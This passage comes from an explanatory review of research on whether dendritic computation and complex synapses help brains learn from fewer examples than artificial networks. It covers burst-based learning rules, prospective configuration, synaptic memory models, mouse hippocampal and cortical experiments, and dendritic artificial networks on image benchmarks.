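Sacramento and colleagues then trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 cells on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using fixed random feedback. To save computing time, they replaced the continuous voltages with a two-step approximation. The network misclassified 1.96% of the test images, compared with 1.53% for a standard network trained by backpropagation. Both error rates are low, but the training set had 55,000 images. The researchers acknowledge that people can learn from a single example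 while networks like theirs need many, and call this an important open problem.

Other groups have used the timing of spikes instead of a cancelling circuit. In Burstprop, which Alexandre Payeur and colleagues published in 2021, each event a cell produces is either a single spike or a burst of several rapid spikes. Input to the cell body sets how often events occur, and input to the apical dendrite sets the probability that an event is a burst. One axon can therefore carry both the ordinary signal and the error. Synapses that tire quickly respond about equally to a burst and a single spike, so they pass the ordinary signal to higher layers. Synapses that strengthen with rapid repetition respond almost only to bursts, so they pass the error to lower layers.

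A synapse in this model changes in proportion to $(B - P\,S)\,E$, where $B$ is the number of bursts, $S$ the number of events, $P$ the usual probability of a burst and $E$ a running average of the synapse's input. A cell with 20 events a second and a usual burst probability of 0.2 should produce 4 bursts a second. If feedback raises the probability to 0.3, the cell produces 6, and the 2 extra bursts strengthen the synapses that were recently active. If the cell produced fewer than 4, those synapses would weaken.

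The original burst model needed separate phases to measure the usual burst probability. BurstCCN, a later version, avoids these phases by adding a second feedback pathway that subtracts the expected number of bursts. Von Hünerbein and colleagues note that the versions with realistic spikes solved only small tasks, such as XOR and simple regression. The models that learned to classify images replaced the spikes with smooth average firing rates. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the burst approach with a separate feedback pathway for each type of cell. Greedy, Zhu and colleagues report that this model learned complex image recognition and reward-driven tasks without separate phases.

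### Are compartments necessary?

Von Hünerbein and colleagues compared these models and found that nearly all of them use much the same principle. A teacher or error signal makes the cell body's activity differ from that of the dendrite that receives ordinary input. Each synapse on that dendrite then changes in proportion to this difference and to its own input, so the dendrite comes to match the cell body.

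They therefore argue that compartments are necessary. Slow chemicals that spread to many cells can't carry a signal about what one particular cell should be doing, and a single voltage can't hold both that signal and the cell's ordinary activity. That leaves separate compartments as the most natural place for the signal.

Two models weaken the claim that neurons need separate compartments to learn in a way similar to backpropagation. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz published a circuit in 2017 in which separate cells carry the errors, so no cell needs compartments, and the circuit still closely follows backpropagation. In 2023, Julian Rossbroich and Friedemann Zenke removed the need for a separate error compartment by combining a broadcast error signal with local inhibitory cells. Our brains could apparently have used more cells instead of more complex ones. A counterargument is that these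 alternatives need implausibly precise wiring, as Sacramento and colleagues argued about the 2017 circuit. But their own model requires inhibition to match feedback almost perfectly, which von Hünerbein and colleagues find hard to reconcile with the biological evidence. They also think it unclear whether the model can send useful errors across more than two areas.

Pau Aceituno and his colleagues also questioned how a neuron could calculate the difference between two of its compartments and deliver the result to the right synapse. They suggested that synapses instead respond to changes in the cell's activity over time. This would avoid the subtraction, but learning would be slow. Some evidence suggests that plasticity depends on both local voltage and the cell's spikes, but nobody has measured the precise relationship that Urbanczik and Senn's rule requires. Tests of dendritic error signals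 in living animals are only beginning to provide the missing data.

The argument also requires very little neuron complexity. Von Hünerbein and colleagues say two or three compartments are enough. The argument does not depend on the 639 compartments of the layer 5 simulation or the 25 independent NMDA spikes of a human cell. They speculate that extra branches might handle different senses or contexts separately, but none of the models they review needs these extra branches. So even if the argument is right, the evidence that human cells are more elaborate than rat cells would not strengthen it.

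### Matching backpropagation is not beating it

Most of these rules approximate gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Von Hünerbein and colleagues call it the "core underlying motif" of the models they review. Sacramento and colleagues proved that their rule is equivalent to backpropagation in a limiting case. *Somato-dendritic Synaptic Plasticity and Error-backpropagation in Active Dendrites* (Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn, 2016) describes its rule for supervised learning as a biological version of backpropagation.

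AI training computes this gradient exactly, so a brain that only approximated it would probably learn slightly less from each example. These theories could help explain how a child can learn a language at all, but not why the child needs far fewer words than a language model.

*Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (Kubo, 2026) added dendritic branches to a network trained with a brain-like learning rule. The branches raised accuracy on images of handwritten Japanese characters from 88.5% to 90.0%, but the branched network needed more passes through the data.

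Some of the models depart from plain gradient descent in ways that might save data. One option is to weight errors by uncertainty. Katharina Wilmes and colleagues (2025) proposed a circuit that divides each error by the variance expected in that situation:

$$e = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where $s$ is the signal, $\mu$ its predicted value and $\sigma^2$ its expected variance. If the signal misses the prediction by 2, the error is 2 when the variance is 1, but only 0.5 when the variance is 4. The network learns quickly from surprises in a reliable situation and mostly ignores them in a noisy one. That could reduce the number of examples needed, because a learner that reacts strongly to noise has to undo what it learned. But an engineer can apply the same formula to a network of point neurons.

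A second option is to use information about how the gradient changes as the weights change. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues designed a model in which a controller sends the output error to every layer at once. The model's weight changes approximate Gauss-Newton optimization, a method that uses this kind of information. Such methods can reach a good solution in fewer steps, but it is less clear whether they need fewer distinct examples, since a step can reuse data the network has already seen.

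*Burst-Dependent Plasticity and Dendritic Amplification Support Target-Based Learning and Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Capone, Lupo and colleagues, 2022) avoids backpropagation by giving a network of bursting neurons a target pattern of internal activity to reproduce. Whatever supplies the target must then do much of the credit assignment, which means working out which connections to change.

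### Changing activity before changing weights

Song and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim to beat backpropagation, using a principle they call prospective configuration. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activity it should have had, and then the weights change to make that activity more likely next time.

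Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that normally expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day an ear injury stops it from hearing the water, though it can still smell the fish. It should lower its expectation of the sound without changing its expectation of the smell.

In a toy version, the sight of the river has a value of 1 and drives one hidden cell, which drives a sound cell and a smell cell. All three connections have a strength of 1, so the hidden cell and both predictions also have a value of 1. The correct values are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation weakens both connections on the route to the sound to 0.8, so at the next river the bear predicts the sound at 0.64. But the connection from the sight to the hidden cell also serves the smell, so the smell prediction falls to 0.8 even though it was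 correct.

Under prospective configuration, the hidden cell first moves to the activity $h$ that best fits all its neighbours. It does this by minimising

$$(h - 1)^2 + (0 - h)^2 + (1 - h)^2$$

The three terms are its mismatches with the sight, the sound and the smell, and their sum is smallest at $h = 2/3$. Each connection then changes to reduce its own remaining mismatch. The connection to the smell cell grows stronger, which makes up for most of what the shared connection loses. With a learning rate of 0.5, which gives about the same progress on the sound, the bear next expects the sound at 0.65 and the salmon at 0.93. The unwanted drop in its expectation of salmon is 7% instead of 20%.

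Less interference should mean less relearning, which would help with both sample efficiency and continual learning. Song and colleagues report that prospective configuration does better than backpropagation when training examples are few, when the environment changes and when tasks are learned in sequence. They also report that it accounts for results from human and animal experiments, such as fear conditioning, that backpropagation can't explain. That makes it a stronger candidate for explaining the gaps between human and AI learning than any rule that only imitates backpropagation. But their tests used networks far smaller than modern language models. Nobody knows yet whether the advantage would hold at that scale, where activity would have to settle before each weight change.

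Prospective configuration doesn't depend on neuron complexity. It arises in energy-based networks, where activity settles in a way that reduces a total mismatch like the sum above. These networks include predictive coding circuits like Whittington and Bogacz's, whose cells have no compartments. The advantage comes from how the network settles, so engineers could get it with ordinary artificial units.

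Dendrites might still be how a brain achieves prospective configuration. According to Song and colleagues, energy-based networks imitated backpropagation in earlier work only because researchers kept activity from changing much before the weights did. Sacramento and colleagues made a similar assumption when they proved that their rule approaches backpropagation as feedback becomes weaker. With strong feedback, a dendritic network would learn differently from backpropagation, perhaps more like prospective configuration. Meulemans and colleagues built a three-compartment model with strong feedback in 2022, and von Hünerbein and colleagues cite an analysis of recordings suggesting that targets strongly influence cortical neurons during learning. If so, brains may learn better than backpropagation because their feedback is strong, and dendrites would be one way of delivering it.

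### Fast learning against slow forgetting

None of these rules preserves a memory for long. When the teaching signal in Urbanczik and Senn's model stops, the average change at each synapse is zero, but individual spikes still strengthen or weaken the synapse slightly, so its strength drifts at random. The cell's behaviour doesn't change dramatically during 10 to 20 seconds of this drift, and Urbanczik and Senn expect a larger network to remain stable for longer, though not for days. Another process must determine which changes last.

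The difficulty is easiest to see with synapses that can only be weak or strong. Suppose a brain stores a sequence of memories in $N$ such synapses. Each memory calls for a random half of the synapses to be strong and the other half weak, and each synapse adopts the required state with probability $q$. Immediately after storage, the synapses match that memory better than chance by an amount proportional to $qN$. Chance matches vary by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio starts at $q\sqrt{N}$. Each later memory resets a fraction $q$ of the synapses, so after $t$ more memories the ratio is

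$$\mathrm{SNR}(t) = q\,\sqrt{N}\,(1-q)^t$$

The memory is effectively lost when this falls to about 1. The table gives results for a million synapses.

| Switching probability $q$ | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Further memories before loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 229 |
| 0.0027 | 2.7 | 367 |

Fast synapses record an event clearly but lose it after nine more memories are stored. Slow synapses keep it forty times as long, but the trace is barely above the noise from the start, so the learner would need to repeat the experience many times to store it securely. Adding synapses hardly helps the fast ones, because their memory lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses, $N$. At $q = 0.5$, increasing $N$ from a million to 100 million raises the lifetime from 9 memories to 12. If synapses change at the best slow rate for each $N$,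 the lifetime grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many synapses hold a memory ten times as long.

### Synapses with hidden states

Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott eased this trade-off in *Cascade models of synaptically stored memories* (2005). Their model synapse is either weak or strong, but each strength has several levels that differ in how easily the synapse switches. A synapse that has just switched starts at the top level, where it can easily switch back. If later experience keeps pushing it toward the strength it already has, it moves down to levels where it is less likely to switch, but its strength stays the same. If there are ten levels and the switching probability halves with each level down, a synapse at the top switches almost every time a new memory requires it to, while one at the bottom switches only once in several hundred times.

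At any moment, some synapses are easy to change and can record a new event clearly, while others are hard to change and preserve old memories. After $t$ further memories, most of the event's remaining signal comes from synapses whose switching probability is about $1/t$, because easier ones have already lost the memory and harder ones barely recorded it. The signal therefore fades roughly as $1/t$, instead of losing a constant fraction with each new memory. The memory starts strong, as with fast synapses, and its lifetime grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, as with slow ones.

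Marcus Benna and Fusi went further in *Computational principles of synaptic memory consolidation* (2016). They compare a synapse to a row of beakers of liquid joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and each experience adds or removes some liquid there. Liquid then seeps through to the others. If $u_k$ is the level in beaker $k$, then

$$C_k \frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1}\,(u_{k-1} - u_k) - g_k\,(u_k - u_{k+1})$$

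where $C_k$ is the size of the beaker and $g_k$ the width of the tube to the next one. Each beaker is twice the size of the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so each beaker responds about four times as slowly as its neighbour. In a row of ten, the last beaker responds about 260,000 times as slowly as the first.

Liquid also flows back, so when a later experience disturbs the first beaker, the deeper ones gradually push it towards its old level and partly restore the old memory. The signal fades roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and a memory lasts until $t$ is nearly as large as $N$.

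| Synapse model | Trace just after one experience | Growth of memory lifetime | Effect of 100 times more synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off, fast | Strong | $\log N$ | A few more memories |
| On/off, slow | Close to noise | $\sqrt{N}$ | 10 times longer |
| Cascade | Strong | About $\sqrt{N}$ | About 10 times longer |
| Benna and Fusi | Strong | Almost $N$ | Almost 100 times longer |

These results assume that memories are random and unrelated, whereas real experiences overlap. The signal-to-noise ratio describes what an ideal observer could learn by inspecting every synapse, and an actual network might recover less. The formulas are therefore better treated as limits on storage than as predictions of what a person will remember.

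If synapses are on/off switches that change slowly, one experience leaves almost no trace, so a lasting memory requires repetition. Synapses with several timescales can record an event from a single exposure and keep it for years. This could help explain how someone remembers a face after one meeting, but not how a child who hears a new word once can use it correctly in a new sentence, because that also requires generalising from the example.

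Engineers usually train artificial networks with weights that can take tens of thousands of values or more, so the steep limits on binary synapses don't apply to them directly. Benna and Fusi's hidden variables could still help to preserve old weights, and in 2018 Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath used them to reduce catastrophic forgetting in artificial networks that learned from reward. They made the connections more complex but kept ordinary units. A neuron can have many-state synapses and still only sum its inputs and fire at a threshold.

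Inhibition could protect memories by switching off plasticity on some dendritic branches while leaving it on in others. This protection would depend on where plasticity occurs rather than on the timescale of synaptic change. It relies on the neuron's structure, but it would work with simple synapses as well as complex ones.

Biological synapses have the components needed to take on many states. *Two-factor synaptic plasticity enables memory consolidation during neuronal burst firing*, a 2026 modelling study, treats a synapse's strength as the product of several components that change over different timescales, including how readily it releases its chemical signal, how many receptors it has and the shape of its spine. The full biochemistry is too poorly known to simulate, so the model reduces these components to two. Urbanczik and Senn also note that new changes in strength stay fragile for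 hours, and that seemingly unrelated events during that time can determine whether they last.

A brain could also divide learning between regions. Sacramento and colleagues suggest that people may learn fast because the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and passes knowledge to the cortex, which learns slowly. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed this division in 1995, using networks of simple units.

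## Animal experiments on fast learning and lasting memory

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus is the part of the brain that learns quickly. The clearest experimental evidence of fast learning within a single neuron also comes from the hippocampus. Many of its pyramidal cells are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field, and are nearly silent elsewhere. New place fields form as an animal gets to know a track, so experimenters recording from a silent cell can watch it gain one.

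### A place field in one lap

Bittner and colleagues reported in 2015 and 2017 that a silent cell can gain a place field in a single trial, and *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* later built on this finding. In the 2017 study, they recorded from inside 27 pyramidal cells in CA1, an area of the hippocampus, while mice ran laps on a treadmill. None of the cells had a place field at first. They gained place fields through plateau potentials, which are rises in voltage that start in the dendrites when calcium flows in and last far longer than an ordinary spike. Seven cells had plateaus naturally, on an average of 1.4 laps. The team used an electric current to induce plateaus in the other 20, on an average of 5.1 laps.

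Hebb's rule doesn't fit these cells. The new place fields began, on average, at the point the mouse had passed 3.8 seconds before the plateau. At that point the cell had hardly been firing, and its voltage hadn't risen. So the synapses that grew stronger had been active without any visible effect on the cell.

The mice's running speed could be used to check how long the window is. In 50 milliseconds, roughly the window of the standard rules, a mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers one centimetre, and doubling its speed adds only one more. If the window is seconds long, a faster mouse should form a noticeably wider place field. Fields were about 2.5 centimetres wider for each extra centimetre per second the mouse was running when the field formed, and speed on later laps made no difference.

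To measure the window directly, the team used slices of mouse hippocampus, stimulating a cell's inputs and producing a plateau at various intervals before or after. Five pairings, 15 seconds apart, were enough. In 58 cells, the strength of the stimulated synapses afterwards, relative to before, roughly followed

$$R(\Delta t) \approx 1 + 2.1\,e^{-|\Delta t|/\tau}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the interval between input and plateau, and $\tau$ is 1.3 seconds if the input came first and 0.7 seconds if the plateau did. For an input 0.75 seconds before the plateau the formula gives 2.2, and the measured value was 2.16.

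| Timing of the input | Strength afterwards (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds before the plateau | 1.2 |
| 2 seconds before | 1.5 |
| 1 second before | 2.0 |
| Same time | 3.1 |
| 1 second after | 1.5 |
| 2 seconds after | 1.1 |

Bittner and colleagues called this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, a 2024 review, explains that the timescale matters because an animal's behaviour unfolds over seconds to minutes, and a rule that works over milliseconds has trouble linking the parts of that behaviour.

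There is good evidence that dendritic events cause the learning rather than just accompany it. In slices, blocking NMDA receptors removed 84% of the strengthening, and blocking one kind of calcium channel removed 73%. In living mice, the calcium channel blocker cut the voltage rise behind a new place field from 6.2 to 1.3 millivolts without shortening the plateaus, though this result rests on only 11 cells. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* (2023), Fan, Kim and colleagues used light to activate individual CA1 cells at chosen places on a virtual track, and the cells then stably represented those places.

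It is less clear how a synapse keeps a record of its input for several seconds. One candidate is CaMKII, an enzyme that stays active after the calcium that switched it on has gone. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, found that this plasticity was severely impaired in mice with a mutation that speeds up the enzyme's signalling. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* still describes the mechanism as unclear.

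A cell changing in a single trial does not show that the animal needed only one trial to learn. In the mice of *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent cells also gained place fields within one lap, but that lap came after an average of 22.6 others. The plasticity rule determines which synapses change once a plateau occurs, but not why a plateau occurs in a particular cell on a particular lap. Bittner and colleagues speculate that novelty, reward or punishment makes plateaus more likely. Whatever triggers plateaus handles a large part of credit assignment, and probably accounts for much of the sample efficiency too.

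Place fields that form quickly can also be overwritten quickly. Milstein and colleagues found that a second plateau close to an existing place field moves the field to the new spot, while a plateau far enough away adds a second field without changing the first. The rule also seems to work less well in the neighbouring hippocampal area CA3, where plateaus only occasionally produced new place fields.

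Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass (2025) turned the rule into a simple memory model in which synapses are either on or off. In the earlier calculation, on/off synapses that change quickly lost a memory within about nine more, but that assumed every synapse could change each time. If each experience causes a plateau in only one cell in 200, the synapses on the other 199 stay as they were. In Wu and Maass's simulations, the network could store an item after one exposure and later recall it from part of the original pattern. It also made the stored traces of similar items more different from each other, an effect psychologists see in human memory.

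The model cells are ordinary point neurons apart from the plateau signal. An engineer would need to add a fading record of recent input and a switch that permits learning, and neither requires a dendritic tree. So the CA1 experiments support the learning-rule claim as an account of how mice learn, but they are weaker evidence that artificial networks need complex neurons to do the same.

### Teaching signals in the cortex

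A plateau marks a moment as worth storing. Theories such as Urbanczik and Senn's require a more specific signal, one that directs each neuron to fire more or less. Such a signal was hard to find because nobody knows which neurons should fire more and which should fire less when an animal learns an ordinary skill.

In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, Francioni, Harnett and colleagues at MIT chose which neurons a mouse had to make more active, and which less, to earn a sugary drink. They linked eight to ten neurons in the mouse's brain to a visual display, and imaged the dendrites and cell bodies of those neurons as the mouse learned. Mice learned the task within a week. According to a summary by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the dendrites of the two groups of neurons received opposite signals during learning, and mice failed to learn when the team suppressed the signals.

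A broadcast chemical such as dopamine could hardly produce these opposite signals, since it would push both groups the same way. But the result is far from showing that the cortex runs backpropagation, because the signals establish only the direction of change, not its size at each connection. Suppressing dendrites may also have deprived the cells of some excitation they needed for other reasons. It is also unclear whether taking a week to learn to control ten neurons counts as fast learning.

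Experiments in the cerebellum, which fine-tunes movement, separate the role of the dendrites from that of the cell body more cleanly. *Autonomous Purkinje cell activation instructs bidirectional motor learning* describes experiments on Purkinje cells, which have exceptionally large dendritic trees. When the researchers excited the cells with light, calcium rose in the dendrites, and synapses active at the same time strengthened or weakened depending on whether the calcium crossed a threshold. This was enough to teach an animal to alter a movement, and the amount of calcium determined the direction of the change. When the researchers used light to make the cells fire from the cell body alone, over the same length of training, the movement didn't adapt, so the output spikes did not cause the learning.

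Other recordings suggest that cortical dendrites signal more than errors. *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* followed mice learning to tell two stimuli apart, only one of which brought a reward. The tufts, the branches at the top of layer 5 cells, became more selective for both stimuli. If they carried only a reward signal, they should have shifted towards the rewarded one. The change outlasted the task, and showing mice the stimuli outside a task slightly reduced selectivity. In another experiment, 20 mice had to adjust a practised lick after the targets moved, and some tuft activity appeared specifically with mistakes that the mouse then corrected. That activity could be a teaching signal or part of producing the correction.

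Dendrites and cell bodies may not act very separately. Beaulieu-Laroche and Toloza (2019), in *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, imaged both parts of layer 5 cells in mice and found their activity highly correlated, whether or not the mice were running or looking at something. This is less damaging than it looks to theories in which the two hold different signals, because these mice were not learning a task. In Urbanczik and Senn's model, the dendrite comes to predict the cell body, so the two should match once there is nothing left to learn. Von Hünerbein and colleagues also cite work from 1996 in which inhibition near the cell body strongly suppressed firing but left the dendrites' responses comparatively intact, so the separation is at least physically possible.

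### Separate branches for separate tasks

The memory claim also requires separation between branches of the same cell. The main evidence for this comes from *Branch-specific dendritic Ca2+ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity* (Cichon and Gan, 2015). They trained mice on different motor tasks, such as running forwards and backwards on a small treadmill, and imaged layer 5 cells in the motor cortex. Of 616 active tuft branches, about 95% had calcium spikes during only one task, but 53% of the trunks, the thick dendrites that the tufts grow from, were active in more than one. The same cell could therefore take part in several tasks while using different branches for each. The calcium spikes caused the synapses that were active at the time to strengthen, and this change was long-lasting.

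Cichon and Gan then switched off a type of inhibitory cell that helps keep different tasks on separate branches. The tasks now often activated the same branches, where synapses that had strengthened during one task weakened during the other. Neuroscience News' *Tracking Dendritic Activity During Learning Reveals How the Brain Encodes and Stores Information*, a copy of the university's press release, reports that the mice lost what they had just learned. This loss, which appeared when the experimenters removed the separation, resembles catastrophic forgetting. *Emergence of Stable Synaptic Clusters on Dendrites Through Synaptic Rewiring* reproduced the separation in a model, in which groups of inputs that fire together settled on their own branches and stayed there when the model learned new patterns.

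Two things make the mouse result less decisive. Switching off inhibitory cells mixes up branches, but it also changes how excitable the whole local circuit is, which could disturb a memory by itself. Also, other teams have often seen calcium signals spread through the entire tuft, and recent measurements of voltage across whole dendritic trees found only weak signs that individual branches act separately. The tasks and brain areas differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but branch separation is still contested.

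Even if storing memories on separate branches is real, it can't protect them indefinitely. If each new task uses one randomly chosen branch out of 25 in every cell, the chance that a given branch is still untouched after 100 more tasks is $(24/25)^{100}$, or about 2%. If each task also involves only one cell in ten, the chance of reuse falls to 1 in 250 per task, and the branch has about a 67% chance of surviving 100 tasks. Using one cell in ten without separate branches would give almost no protection, so branches and sparse activity work well together. But a network of point neurons would do equally well if it had 25 times as many units and used one in 250 of them for each task. For memory, too, a branch may add roughly as much as one extra point neuron.

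Spines provide evidence on a longer timescale. In a 2009 study, Yang, Pan and Gan repeatedly imaged the same dendrites in mice and found that new spines formed when the mice learned a motor skill or had a new sensory experience. Most of these spines soon disappeared, but a small fraction lasted, potentially for the rest of the animal's life. Most spines left over from early development also persisted. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*, a 2020 review, reports that new spines tend to appear in clusters. After repeated training on a motor task, clustered spines in the mouse motor cortex outlasted isolated ones, even after training stopped. After mice learned about a particular setting, more than 42% of new spines in another cortical area formed in clusters, and these remained largely stable for weeks.

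*Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* reports that rats that learned acrobatics had denser synapses in the motor cortex as they went from acquiring the skill to maintaining it. All of these findings are correlations between learning and structure. The growth of new synapses is also weak evidence about neuron complexity, since a point neuron can gain and lose connections too. The clusters are more relevant, because a synapse's position matters only if neighbouring synapses interact. Spines that last a mouse's lifetime of about two years don't settle Fitch's objection about lifelong memories, because a person may remember a childhood word for seventy years.

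### A cell that learns when to pause

Fredrik Johansson and colleagues (2014) tested whether memory can take a form other than stronger or weaker connections between neurons. An animal that repeatedly hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells help time the blink by pausing their firing at the right moment. The usual explanation was that other cells supply a sequence of signals at different delays, and the Purkinje cell only has to pick out the one that arrives on time.

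Johansson and colleagues worked with ferrets and replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the fibres that feed the Purkinje cell, so the input carried no information about time. The cells still learned to pause with the right timing, over hundreds of milliseconds, and the pauses remained when a drug blocked the nearby inhibitory cells. The team concluded that the timing mechanism is inside the cell.

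This is probably the best animal evidence for the computation claim, since a point neuron can't produce a delayed response to an untimed input. But animals typically need hundreds of trials to learn a well-timed blink, so this ability doesn't make the learning quick.

### Species as a control

Nearly all of these experiments used rodents. Mice have plateau potentials, branch-specific spikes and, apparently, teaching signals specific to individual neurons, and the layer 5 cell in the copying experiment was a rat's. If complex neurons explain why animals learn some things faster than AI systems do, the explanation should apply to mice too, and it may hold for learning where things are on a track. But the best-documented data gap between people and AI is in language, which rodents don't learn, so something more must have evolved in humans.

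A honeybee has about a million neurons and no cortex, but it can learn that an odour predicts sugar from a few pairings, sometimes from one. This kind of fast learning therefore doesn't need a large brain or pyramidal cells. This doesn't show that point neurons are enough, because insect neurons also have branches that process signals locally. And bees evolved to find food by smell, so they have a strong prior for learning this association.

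Human dendrites differ from those of other mammals in more than their length and the graded spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded. In 2018, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Harnett and colleagues compared layer 5 cells from human surgical tissue with rat cells. Input to the far ends of the human dendrites had less influence on the cell body, even when the dendrites spiked, and the human cells fired fewer bursts. The parts of the human cell are therefore more independent, which could be taken as greater complexity, though a dendrite that barely affects its cell's output contributes little to the computation. Fewer bursts also fit poorly with theories like Burstprop, in which bursts carry the error signal.

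Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues extended the comparison to ten mammals in 2021. In nine of them, species with larger layer 5 cells had proportionally more of certain ion channels, so the total for a given volume of brain stayed about the same. Human cells had far fewer than this rule predicts, but nobody has shown that this difference helps people learn. Having fewer channels would also save energy, which alone might explain why human cells have so few.

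Comparing human and rat neurons cannot settle whether neuron complexity explains why people learn from less data, because too much else changed in human evolution. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than a thousand times as many as a mouse's. A mouse is an adult at about two months, while a child spends well over a decade growing up among people who talk to it, correct it and teach it what earlier generations worked out. Because only humans have all of these advantages, comparing species cannot show how much each contributes. The difference in how hard human and rat neurons are to copy looks modest beside them.

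The way around this is to change the neurons within one species. Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues did something close to it in 2021, when they gave mice SRGAP2C, a gene found only in humans. Pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the mice's cortex received more connections from other cortical cells, and the mice became better at learning to tell sensations apart. A human feature of neurons can therefore improve learning in a mouse, but the improvement may have come from the extra connections rather than from a change in how each cell combines its inputs.

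Of the three claims, animal experiments best support the one about learning rules, or at least the part about brains using events in dendrites to determine which synapses change. The memory claim depends heavily on Cichon and Gan's result, which needs to be repeated with a manipulation that doesn't affect the rest of the circuit. The ferret results support the computation claim but don't connect it to learning from less data. None of the experiments measured how many examples an animal would need if its neurons were simpler and everything else stayed the same, and it is hard to see how an experiment in a living brain could.

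## Experiments with artificial networks that have dendrites

An engineer can build an artificial network with and without dendrites, train both versions on the same examples and compare the results, which is impossible in a living brain. Researchers have run this comparison repeatedly in the past few years, mostly with small images.

### One dendritic layer, step by step

Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, describe an image-recognition network whose cells have several branches each. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025. Each branch receives 16 pixels of the image. The cell follows the summing model given earlier, but each branch's link to the cell body has its own strength, and the cell body applies a second nonlinearity:

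$$y = f\Big(\sum_j c_j\, f(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}_j + b_j) + b\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the pixels that reach branch $j$, $c_j$ is the strength of that branch's link to the cell body, and $b_j$ and $b$ are offsets. The function $f$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1.

Suppose a cell has two branches, each with two inputs and no offsets. One branch has inputs of 1 and 0.5 with weights of 0.8 and −0.4, so its sum is 0.6. The other has inputs of 0.2 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and −0.6, so its sum is −0.5. After the branch nonlinearity, these become 0.6 and −0.05. If the links to the cell body have strengths of 1.5 and 2, the cell body receives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and that is the cell's output. A point neuron with the same connections would add everything at once and get 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, for an output of −0.01, because it has no branch nonlinearity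 to stop the second branch's inputs from cancelling the first's.

Chavlis and Poirazi model dendrites in software by starting with an ordinary network that has two hidden layers, one for the branches and one for the cell bodies. They make it "dendritic" by removing most of the connections in a particular pattern and keeping them at zero throughout training.

The saving is large. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories, the most accurate fully connected network in their tests had hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units. A dendritic network with the same number of units would have 2,048 branches, four for each of 512 cell bodies. Each picture has 784 pixels, so the parameters, including offsets, are:

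| Connections | Dendritic network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 2,048 × 17 = 34,816 | 2,048 × 785 = 1,607,680 |
| First to second hidden layer | 2,048 + 512 = 2,560 | 512 × 2,049 = 1,049,088 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 5,130 | 5,130 |
| Total | 42,506 | 2,661,898 |

About 60% of the reduction in parameters comes from limiting each branch to 16 pixels, and the rest comes from linking each branch to only one cell body. If every branch received the whole picture, the dendritic network would still have 1.6 million parameters.

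### What the branches improved

Chavlis and Poirazi tested networks on five sets of images. They tried giving each branch random pixels, a small patch of the image, a patch near those of the cell's other branches, or the whole image. The table gives the best accuracy of each kind of network, averaged over five runs.

| Images | Dendritic, 16 pixels per branch | Dendritic, whole picture per branch | Fully connected |
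|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 90.3% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) | 91.9% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Letters and digits (Extended MNIST) | 83.8% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 57.0% | 60.1% | 49.1% |

The gains were at most about a point, except on the photographs. More importantly, networks with 16 pixels per branch matched the best fully connected network while using between a tenth and a thousandth as many parameters.

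The gap on photographs is less impressive than it looks, because 60% is a poor score for CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, have long exceeded 90%. Both convolutional networks and branches that receive a small patch have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which doesn't require a complex neuron. But patches can't fully explain the gap, because the branches that received the whole picture did best on the photographs. *DMixNet* reports improvements of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on two harder photo collections for a stronger image classifier with dendritic units.

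Sparsity alone might account for these gains, since a network with few connections can memorise less. Chavlis and Poirazi therefore compared their networks with randomly wired sparse ones, giving both the same kinds of input. The dendritic networks' advantage shrank but didn't disappear. They acknowledge that some random sparse networks come close to the dendritic ones, and argue that the dendritic tree is useful because it supplies a good sparse pattern without a search that takes a lot of computation. That is a reasonable case for using dendrites in engineering, but a sparse network of point neurons still gets much of the benefit.

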